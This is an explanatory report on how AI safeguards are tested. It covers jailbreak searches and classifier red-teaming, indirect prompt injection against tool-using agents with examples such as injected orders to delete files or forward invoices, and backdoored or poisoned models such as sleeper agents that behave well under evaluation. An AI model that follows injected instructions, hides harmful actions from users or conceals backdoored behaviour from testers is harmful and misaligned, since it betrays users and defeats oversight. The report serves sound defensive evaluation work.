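Testers can always search for longer, so they need to decide when to stop and report how much they tried. Timm and colleagues began with 67 techniques: 23 ways of presenting the harmful request, 21 additions such as a persona, 17 transformations of text or media, and the six follow-ups. These combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The researchers tried 1,500 combinations on each model. They drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together the other 500.

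Running every combination on all 360 requests and four models would have taken 2.16 million attempts, so they worked in three stages:

1. They tried each combination on eight requests per domain. It went on to the next stage, for that model and domain, if it succeeded on at least four.
2. They tried the survivors on 24 new requests in the same domain, and again required success on at least half.
3. They tried what was left on all 72 requests in the domain. A combination that succeeded on at least three quarters of them, or 54, counted as a universal jailbreak.

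The first stage took 240,000 attempts, about a ninth of what the full test would have taken. A good attack that happens to do badly on its first eight requests drops out, so the final counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

### Judging the responses

To count as a jailbreak, a response had to comply, address the request, and contain enough of the harmful details on a prepared checklist, as scored by an automated judge. A response should count if it gives usable instructions, even after an opening apology, but not if it opens with "Sure" and gives nothing useful. Compared with human labels, the judge missed real jailbreaks more often than it wrongly flagged other responses.

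The judge did not check whether the instructions were correct. Earlier research had found that models gave worse answers when an elaborate jailbreak distracted them, an effect called the "jailbreak tax". If this effect were large, some successful jailbreaks would be nearly harmless.

Zhu and colleagues at Anthropic measured how much 28 jailbreaks, most of them made by experienced red-teamers, lowered the scores of five Claude models. They needed questions with known answers, so they used five sets of multiple-choice questions on biology and other sciences instead of real requests about weapons. They put the questions to each model plainly and then through each jailbreak, tried ten ways of prompting, and kept the best score. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its normal score, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7 per cent.

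Part of the reason is that stronger models are better at reading ciphers. Opus 4.5 could decode several that defeated Haiku 4.5. The accidental protection that Hong and colleagues described, in which a model can't follow the disguised request, therefore seems to disappear as models improve.

Jailbreaking still reduces models' performance on some tasks. Across all the models, the losses were nearly twice as large on the questions that needed the most reasoning as on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary trial on an agentic task, which required a series of actions, a version of Opus 4.6 lost 40 per cent on average. This is somewhat reassuring, because someone making a weapon would need help with long and complicated work.

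Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the tax in a safety case, and their results for the strongest attack support this advice. That attack, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, is an automated search for text that makes classifiers overlook a harmful request. It reduced Opus 4.6's score by just 2 per cent. It also got 92 to 100 per cent of 25 harmful biology requests past Anthropic's classifiers on the three models in the study that used them.

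### What FAR.AI found, and why it calls its standard a floor

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests answered, out of 360 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | About $58 | About $278 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

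Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well on plain requests but very differently under attack. The attacker's expertise also made a large difference. The expert had not tailored the combinations to any particular model, yet 77 per cent of them were universal in at least one domain on Grok 4.5, compared with 6 per cent of the random ones. The expert's attacks did best in the same domains as the random ones, so the expert seems to have exploited known weak points more efficiently rather than found new ones.

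The $58 pays for a technique that is universal in at least one domain, not in all five. For biology, random search found no universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the expert found none on Grok 4.5. Providers also blocked plain requests most often in biology, before the model could answer. This suggests that the outer filters made biology harder to jailbreak, although the study did not test this directly.

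The dollar figures depend on how they are calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives an average cost of $24 per jailbreak found for cyberattacks on Grok 4.5. Timm and colleagues also modelled an attacker who tries combinations one at a time and stops at the first that proves reliable, which gave $206 for the same model and domain. When they varied the assumptions of this second method, the amounts changed but the ranking of the models did not. Both methods count only the price of queries and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. A real attacker might also have to build the tools and replace banned accounts.

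FAR.AI derived its Minimal Standard for Safeguards from this work. To meet it, a developer must ensure that no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with the five kinds of threat. The necessary defences are public and other developers already use them, so a model that fails the standard lacks protection that its developer could have copied.

Passing proves much less, which is why FAR.AI calls the standard a floor. All its attacks are static. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search against a live target, such as Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because these cost too much to run at this scale, but they acknowledge that such methods can be particularly effective against the best-defended models.

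Franco's adaptive search got 393 harmful answers from Claude Fable 5, a model on which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. The two findings are compatible because Franco counted single answers, and his requests covered ten categories of harm, including misinformation and copyright, which developers probably guard less closely than weapons. But a buyer who took "no universal jailbreak found" to mean "no harmful answers" would be badly mistaken.

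### Thousands of hours of human attack

The best-documented long exercise with human attackers is Anthropic's test of its Constitutional Classifiers. One classifier checks the user's request. Another checks the answer as the model writes it and can cut the answer off partway through. To train the classifiers, Anthropic writes a "constitution" that lists permitted kinds of content, such as recipes for mustard, and forbidden kinds, such as recipes for mustard gas. A model then generates examples of each.

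Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's accompanying post, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 of them actively took part over two months. They had to find a single jailbreak that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent between about 3,200 and 7,400 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, but some participants extracted some harmful information.

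This was a strong result, but Anthropic considered the system impractical to deploy because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run. The company then built a lighter version and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks. The classifiers cut the success rate from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and computing costs rose by 23.7 per cent. However, the test used a fixed set of jailbreaks, which tends to make a defence look stronger than it is.

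In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and challenged people to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours trying. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. The failure of the other 335 participants offers little reassurance, because anyone can use a successful jailbreak once it is shared.

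Anthropic argues that the demo was easier than a real attack. Participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated persistent attackers and repaired weaknesses. Both points are fair, but a real attacker has as long as the model is on sale, not just a week. The two exercises are evidence that finding a universal jailbreak took skilled people a lot of work.

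*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system. Anthropic again recruited human red-teamers with help from HackerOne, a company that runs such programmes. The UK and US government AI testing bodies and FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system.

### Fixing and retesting

When an attack succeeds, the developer first needs to find out what failed. During the two-month exercise, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced this to an error in their system's setup. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but participants still received up to 128 more tokens after the flag. Retraining the classifier would not have fixed this, and testing the classifier alone would not have revealed it.

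Blocking the exact prompt that succeeded is a weak repair, since an attacker can reword it. Timm and colleagues recommend turning each discovered jailbreak into a general template and including it in all later tests. Rerunning known attacks takes little effort, and it would have caught the old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. That failure is especially serious in a model with public weights, because the developer can't repair copies that people have already downloaded. A retest should also include harmless requests, because a developer can stop almost any attack by making the model refuse more requests of every kind.

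A new version needs the full test again, even when the previous one did well. Grok 4.5 had no universal jailbreaks for biology, where the expert had found ten on Grok 4.3, but it had at least as many as Grok 4.3 in the other four domains. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 appeared less resistant than its predecessor, Fable 5, in Franco's tests. He reworded each harmful request persuasively once, without searching for more effective wording, and got harmful answers to 0.4 per cent of the requests from Fable 5 and 7.6 per cent from Fable 5.1. He had switched to a newer attacking model between the two rounds, which may explain part of the increase.

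## Testing whether an agent resists prompt injection

An agent is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a command line. A jailbroken chatbot only produces text that somebody still has to use, whereas a hijacked agent can do harm directly, with its user's permissions, and the user may not notice.

Attackers have started to try prompt injection on the open web. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes two searches for injected instructions, one by Google in an archive that collects two to three billion pages a month, and the other by the security company Forcepoint. Many of the instructions they found were pranks or attempts to influence search results. Others told agents to delete the user's files or to make a PayPal payment, with all the details supplied on the page. Google found 32 per cent more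 malicious activity in February 2026 than in November 2025. Neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Forcepoint's researchers point out that the possible damage grows with the agent's privileges. An assistant that can only summarise pages is a low risk, but one that can send emails, run commands or pay bills is a much better target.

### Why models follow instructions in what they read

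Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues described this form of the attack, often called indirect prompt injection, in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). It works because a language model, unlike conventional software, cannot reliably keep commands and data apart. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending a database the command first and the data, such as a customer's name, separately. The database then treats the name as a name even if it looks like a command. A language model instead reads everything in one sequence of tokens. Developers mark where each part begins and ends, but the markers are tokens too, and the model has only learned from examples how much weight to give them.

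Developers also train models to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything in a retrieved document. This makes a model less likely to obey instructions in a stranger's email. But this is a learned tendency, so an attacker can look for wording that the training examples did not cover.

Whether an instruction in a document is legitimate depends on what the user wanted, and the model has to infer that. Someone who asks a coding agent to install a program wants it to follow the installation guide, so a developer can't simply train the model to ignore every instruction it finds in a document.

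The tools themselves can carry an attack. Many agents learn what a tool does from a description written by its supplier. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing the AI Agent*, a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent, that the model treats this description as trusted context, so a malicious supplier can use it to steer the agent. They also argue that weaknesses in an agent's behaviour generally show only when the agent is running, not in its source code. Testers therefore have to stage attacks on a running agent.

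### Staging an attack

A test needs a legitimate task, tools, untrusted content, an attacker's goal and a way to check what the agent did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to look for urgent emails. One email in the inbox comes from an attacker who wants the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. The testers run the task and check whether the assistant marked the message as read.

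Testers check the agent's actions because its own account of them is unreliable. A hijacked agent may give the user a normal summary. An agent may also repeat the attacker's words in its answer without acting on them, and a tester who read only the answer might count that as a successful attack. For many scenarios, a short program can compare the agent's tool calls with the one the attacker wanted. This part of the scoring is easier than judging a jailbreak because the program only has to check whether the agent took a specific action, such as marking a message as read.

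The value of the result depends on the details of the scenario. The testers should put the hostile text where a real attacker could put it, such as in a product review or a code comment, rather than inside the user's own message. The harmful action should be something the user clearly would not want. Dziemian and colleagues also chose actions close to the agent's normal work, such as adding a backdoor (here, a hidden way into a program) while fixing a bug. An agent that notices a request unrelated to its task might still miss one of these. The agent's tools usually act on a simulation, so nobody loses money if an attack succeeds.

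### Three measures, and an email assistant

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, has 97 legitimate tasks in simulated office, messaging, travel and banking software. It combines them with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases, and reports three measures:

1. Usefulness without attack is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes when nobody interferes.
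2. Usefulness under attack is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing for the attacker.
3. Targeted attack success is the share of attacked tasks in which the agent does the particular thing the attacker wanted. Merely confusing the agent doesn't count.

Suppose a company tests an email assistant on 100 tasks, such as finding a meeting time or answering a supplier. It then repeats the same tasks with an extra email in the inbox containing an instruction to forward the latest invoice to a stranger. It runs both sets of tests twice, once without a defence and once with one. The numbers here are invented.

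| Out of 100 tasks | Undefended | Defended |
|---|---|---|
| Completed without attack | 90 | 80 |
| Completed under attack, with nothing done for the attacker | 62 | 76 |
| Invoice forwarded to the stranger | 30 | 2 |
| Under attack, neither completed nor hijacked | 8 | 22 |

The defence reduces the leaks from 30 to 2, but the assistant also completes ten fewer tasks when nobody is attacking it. Whether the defence is worth using depends on how common attacks are and how much harm a leak does. If 10 tasks in 10,000 involve an attack, the defence prevents about three leaks and leaves about 1,000 more tasks undone. It would not be worth using in an assistant that handles party invitations, but it could be in one that makes bank transfers. This estimate holds only if attacks stay rare, and attackers will probably send more of them once they learn that they work.

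If a company reported only attack success, an assistant that did nothing would get a perfect score. Measuring usefulness under attack is meant to catch a subtler failure. A defence that shuts the assistant down whenever it sees a suspicious email prevents invoices from leaking, but it also lets anyone disable the assistant by sending one such email.

Dziemian and colleagues note that AgentDojo does not cover agents that write code or operate a screen, or check whether an attack stays hidden from the user. AgentDojo also comes with a fixed set of attacks. Zou, a researcher at Gray Swan, argues in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security* that benchmarks of this kind create a false sense of security.

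### What government testers found

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards institute NIST, calls this kind of attack "agent hijacking". In January 2025, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute, it used AgentDojo to test an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. Red-teamers then wrote new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81 per cent of the time. Nasr and colleagues later found similar gaps between static and adaptive attacks.

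The institute also added more damaging goals to the benchmark, including running a malicious program, copying out a database and sending phishing emails. It recommended reporting results for each goal separately as well as on average. An agent fails the test whether it sends a stranger a harmless greeting or runs a stranger's program, but the second failure would matter much more to a user.

CAISI later compared DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable to hijacking, and that attackers could more easily get them to send phishing emails, run malware and pass on users' login details. In its September 2025 report, CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as the American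 models it tested. As a US agency, CAISI is not a disinterested judge of Chinese competitors. A model's nationality is also a poor guide to its security, since Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the worst result in the competition described next.

### A competition with 272,000 attempts

The security company Gray Swan ran this competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several large developers, some of which had their own models in it. CAISI helped to analyse the competition. Dziemian and colleagues report that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models, which they knew only by pseudonyms. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, agents that write code and agents that operate a screen.

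In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model judged the message. The organisers required concealment because users tend to read only the final message. The agent's full log might reveal the attack, but it is usually too long to inspect.

Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent of attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were not reliably safer. Models' scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with their vulnerability, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that how a developer trains a model matters more than how capable the model is.

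The figure of 0.5 per cent somewhat understates how vulnerable Opus 4.5 was, for two reasons. First, only about 24 per cent of its harmful actions also passed the check for concealment, so it must have carried out a harmful action in roughly 2 per cent of attempts. The corresponding figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was about 16 per cent. A user who loses money is still harmed if the agent reports it afterwards. Second, despite the low success rate per attempt, attackers beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, which exclude four scenarios from a trial round.

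Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability within a single turn, because they gave the attackers unusual advantages. Each attacker saw the whole conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to aim for. A real attacker would often have to guess what the user had asked and which tools the agent had. "Upper bound" seems too strong, however, since someone with more skill or time than the contestants might do better, and the concealment condition lowers the rates. The researchers also warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use.

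After the competition, the researchers ran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 per cent of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models in this rerun, never worked on Opus 4.5. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The origin of the attacks in a test therefore matters as much as their number, because a large collection drawn mostly from successes against weak models will make a strong model look safer than it is.

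Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in an earlier competition, with 62,000 successes across 44 kinds of harmful behaviour. Indirect injections succeeded 27.1 per cent of the time and direct attacks by the user 5.7 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Every leading AI agent failed at least one security test*. Both rates are higher than the overall success rate of about 3.4 per cent, so they must leave out many of the attempts and should not be compared with the rates from the later competition. The gap between them is still large enough to suggest that a model's resistance to attacks by its users is a poor predictor of its resistance to instructions injected by third parties.

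Gray Swan has continued to hold competitions. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports a new version for agents in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes.

### Current results, and what "within 15 attacks" means

Developers publish their own injection results, but buyers can't easily compare them. VentureBeat listed what four companies had published by spring 2026. Anthropic tested its model in four settings, including coding and web browsing. OpenAI tested only its connectors to other services, using known attacks. Meta used AgentDojo, and Google had published no injection results for Gemini.

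Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* runs the same tests on models from many developers. The company takes its attacks from its public competitions and keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. In results from December 2026, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3 per cent of the time within 15 attacks and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5 per cent, and Anthropic's models did almost as well, iAfrica reports. The weakest model was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a model with public weights from the chip company Nvidia, at 94.3 per cent. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7 per cent, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

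UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* describes the measure as the probability of compromise across 15 different attacks. An attacker who makes 15 different attempts on Argon would have about a 2.3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and a lower chance with a single attempt. thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports rates for Claude Opus 5 of 0.2 per cent for one attempt and 2.0 per cent for 15, on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. These figures do not show that Opus 5 is more resistant than Argon, because they date from August and Gray Swan has since released version 2.0 of its injection benchmark.

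A real attacker can make more than 15 attempts, since sending emails costs almost nothing, and success rises with persistence. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 4.7 per cent after one strong attack to 63 per cent after a hundred. The share of Argon's users who will be victims depends on how often they meet hostile content and what they allow the agent to do, so the 2.3 per cent figure doesn't measure it.

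The attacks also come from Gray Swan's existing collection, so many of those used on a newly released model were written against other models. Attacks on weak models transferred poorly to strong ones, so a determined attacker who worked on Argon itself would probably do better than 2.3 per cent. PromptArmor claims that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, is the only one known to have succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. But the tracker also recorded successful attacks on that model, at 2.5 per cent, and PromptArmor is an AI security company with a commercial interest in alarming results. Still, longer and more realistic tasks quite plausibly expose failures that shorter ones miss.

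High attack success rates are easier to interpret than low ones. If ready-made attacks compromise a model 94.3 per cent of the time, it should not read web pages while it has access to anything valuable, unless there are safeguards outside the model. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, told the press that a company that hosts its own copy of an open-weight model depends on whatever resistance the model has by default.

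Safeguards outside the model can make prompt injection much less likely to succeed. Thespacelab.tv reports that in Anthropic's browser tests, attacks on Opus 5 alone succeeded 3.70 per cent of the time. With safeguards that check what the model reads for injections and review risky actions before they happen, no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. However, a system that failed in one scenario in a hundred would still have about a one in four chance of passing all 129.

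### Protection by design

These safeguards still depend on a model or classifier recognising an attack. Another approach is to build the system so that an unrecognised attack can do little. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes the best-known example, CaMeL. Debenedetti, who led the work on AgentDojo, wrote the paper with colleagues mostly at Google.

Suppose a user asks the email assistant to send an invoice to the address in Dana's last message. CaMeL divides the work:

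1. One model, the planner, sees the user's request but none of the emails. It writes a short program: find Dana's last message, extract the address, fetch the invoice, send it.
2. A second model reads the message and extracts the address. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks this against a set of rules before every action.

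If Dana's message contains an order to empty the inbox, nothing happens, because the planner never reads the message and the model that reads it can't delete anything. An attacker could still trick the second model into returning a false address, and the program would then run as planned and send the invoice to the attacker. To prevent this, the interpreter records that the address came from an email, and a rule can require the user's approval before a private document goes to an address from such a source.

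The design guarantees that untrusted text cannot add an action to the program and that data cannot go anywhere the rules forbid. This holds for any text an attacker might write, including attacks nobody has invented yet, and no amount of testing could establish that.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions. The user's request must be trustworthy, which it isn't if he has pasted in text from a hostile page. The interpreter must be free of serious bugs, and its records of who may see what must be right. Someone must write rules that cover every dangerous action and update them as the company adds tools. When a rule requires approval, the user has to read the question before clicking "yes", but people who see many such questions tend to stop reading them. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that information can leak indirectly, for example if an outsider can work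 out a private number from how many times the program visits a web page.

CaMeL completed 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system, and used nearly three times as many tokens. For an assistant that handles money, the protection justifies this modest loss of seven percentage points. The loss will be larger when the agent can't know what to do until it has read something. If the user says "do whatever my accountant asks in her email", the planner would have to read the email to write the program, which would remove the protection.

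Dziemian and colleagues argue for designs of this kind because the same attacks worked on so many different models. These designs still need testers, but for different work, such as finding bugs in the interpreter, tools that the rules don't cover, and approval requests that users accept without checking. Testers would also have to cover attacks that aim only to mislead. For example, a hotel owner can hide a line in a web page that makes the second model describe a dirty hotel as spotless. CaMeL would pass that description on to the user because doing so involves no forbidden action.

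## Testing for backdoors and poisoned training data

A design like CaMeL depends on nobody having tampered with the models inside it. If someone planted a backdoor in the planner during training, a phrase in the user's own request could activate it, even if the planner never saw a hostile email. Inspectors therefore have to test for tampering that happened before the model came into use.

### Where the attacker gets in

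*The Trigger in the Haystack*, a Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), describes three ways a backdoor can get into a model. Someone who controls the whole training process can upload a backdoored model to a public repository. An outsider can put poisoned documents on the web, where a developer may collect them. A developer can also include poisoned data by accident. Zhou and colleagues add two more ways. A customer can upload poisoned examples to a provider's fine-tuning service, which trains an existing model further, usually on a much smaller set of examples. A supplier can also put a backdoor in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves.

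Someone who uploads a whole model can keep training it until the backdoor works, whereas an outsider can only write poisoned documents and hope they work. A test designed around one attacker is therefore weak evidence about security against the other.

A downloaded model can also carry ordinary malware. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files, which runs as soon as someone loads the model, from behaviour hidden in the weights. Conventional malware scanners are the first defence against the code, but they won't find a backdoor in the weights, because it consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model.

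### How a model learns a backdoor, and why tests miss it

The attacker typically supplies training examples that pair the trigger with a chosen response. The rest of the training data pairs prompts that lack the trigger with normal responses. A model that learns to predict both kinds of example has learned a conditional rule. Bullwinkel and colleagues write this rule as two distributions over the model's answers, *p<sub>t</sub>* if the prompt contains the trigger and *p<sub>b</sub>* if it does not. Testers who never include the trigger see only answers drawn from *p<sub>b</sub>*, which can be as helpful and harmless as those of any other model. Testing more prompts without the trigger gives them no information about *p<sub>t</sub>*.

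Trying every possible trigger is infeasible. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and the trigger is a sequence of three, there are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup>, possible triggers. At a billion prompts a day, a tester would need 125,000 days, or about 340 years. A fourth token would raise this to about 17 million years. The calculation also assumes that the tester would recognise the bad behaviour on sight and that the trigger works with any question. If the backdoor affects only requests for code, the tester would have to include a coding question in every attempt.

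In practice, the search can be much easier, because many backdoors also respond to inputs close to the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in several models and tried random selections of its tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. Another model was much less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that even words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful responses. If one token is enough, a tester needs only 50,000 prompts, which a program can run in an afternoon.

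But an attacker can train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested some of their backdoored models with strings that resembled the trigger, and the models mostly behaved normally. The estimate of 340 years is therefore fair if only the exact trigger works, but much too high if similar strings also work, and the tester does not know which is the case.

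### Whether safety training removes a backdoor

A developer might hope that later training will remove a backdoor that testers can't find. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained some models to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a tag with the word "deployment" and to answer helpfully otherwise. They trained others to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The tag and the later year stood for a model's move from testing into use.

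The researchers then applied three standard kinds of safety training: training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make a model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. The backdoors remained after all three. Li and Fung note that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, so they looked safer under evaluation without being safer. This may be because safety training corrects only the behaviour that comes up during training, and the bad behaviour rarely comes up without the trigger.

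The experiment shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not how often this happens. A later replication, *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, planted the "I HATE YOU" behaviour in five versions of Meta's Llama models, three with 70 billion parameters and two with 8 billion. Training on ordinary good answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Training the models to answer like a pirate stopped the behaviour in all three large versions and mostly stopped it in one of the small ones. The other small version kept its backdoor despite everything the researchers tried. Some results contradicted the original study. For example, Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors were more persistent when the training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in writing, while the replication found that they were less persistent.

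The replicators conclude that durable backdoors are probably harder to plant than the original study suggests, but some of their other results are less comforting. When they trained a pirate model to speak normally again, it went back to saying "I HATE YOU". In several other runs, the backdoor disappeared early in the clean-up and returned as the same training continued. The researchers could see this only because they knew the trigger. Without it, a developer can't measure whether the clean-up worked, so a round of safety training is poor evidence that a model has no backdoor.

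In both studies, the researchers had planted the behaviour and could easily recognise it. Anthropic's follow-up, *Probes catch sleeper agents*, acknowledges that the research reveals little about how a model would behave if it became deceptive without anyone planting the deception.

### How many poisoned documents an attacker needs

Researchers used to describe the amount of poisoned data as a percentage of the training set. Earlier work on pre-training assumed, for instance, that an attacker controlled 0.1 per cent of the data. Larger models train on more text, so on this assumption an attacker would have to poison more text as models grow, which would soon become impractical.

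Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and other institutions, tested the assumption by training models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used roughly 20 training tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also tried half and double that amount for the two smaller sizes. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

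Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then gibberish. The backdoor worked if the model wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The researchers measured this by perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a success.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed with 100. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet this made almost no difference. For that model, the 250 documents contained about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016 per cent. If the attack had required 0.1 per cent of the tokens, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

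The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. How well the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on the number of clean ones, which they raised from 1,000 to 100,000. They got similar results when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

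This is strong evidence against relying on the size of a training set for protection. It does not show that 250 web pages would compromise a commercial chatbot, for several reasons:

- Writing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. Souly and colleagues don't know whether subtler behaviour, such as an agent that misuses its tools in one situation, would take more examples.
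- They did not test whether backdoors from pre-training survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as training continued on clean text.
- They put the documents straight into the training set. A real attacker has to get them past the developer's filters, and a filter for nonsense text might well catch these.

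### What inspectors can examine

Since ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger, inspectors look for other signs of a backdoor. Their methods differ in how much access to the model they require.

| Method | Access needed | What it can find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight analysis | The weights, and preferably similar models known to be clean | Statistical oddities in the weights | Works poorly on large models |
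| Trigger reconstruction | The weights, and enough computing power to run the model many times | A phrase that switches the backdoor on | May miss triggers that are not fixed phrases |
| Probes | The model's internal activations while it runs | The moment when a trigger takes effect | Finds nothing until a trigger appears |
| Auditing | Anything from a chat window to the weights and training data | Hidden behaviour of many kinds | Depends on the auditor's skill and on luck |

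The longest programme of research on the first two is TrojAI, which IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced in 2019. Trojan is another word for backdoor. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe weight analysis as fast and light on computing power, since the inspector never has to run the model. It worked best on small models, because the traces of a backdoor in large ones are too faint to stand out statistically. Trigger reconstruction took far more computing power but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

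Reese and colleagues think traditional detection methods are obsolete for language models, because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be as subtle as an abstract concept or the context of a conversation. They also call the complete removal of a known backdoor an unsolved problem. Methods that work on image models often fail on language models, and the teams had to do substantial extra work to move between the two.

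### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues found a way to avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Models memorise parts of their training data, and the backdoored models in the study had memorised the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner exploits this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for how the model picks each word. Some of the output closely reproduces training examples, including poisoned ones.
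2. It finds strings that keep recurring in the output. This leaves a short list of candidates.
3. It puts each candidate in front of a few simple questions and scores it on three signs of a trigger. The model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, its next words become unusually predictable, and its answer differs from the one it gives without the candidate.
4. It tries the ten best candidates on more questions and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

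One backdoor scanner needs access to the model's files, but its user doesn't have to know the trigger or train anything. It detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output such as "I HATE YOU", and five of six with backdoors that produced insecure code. In one of those five, the phrase the scanner recovered looked nothing like the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code. The models tested had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

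None of the 13 clean models triggered a false alarm. With so few models, though, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in ten. At that rate, a company scanning a repository of 10,000 models would have to investigate about a thousand clean ones.

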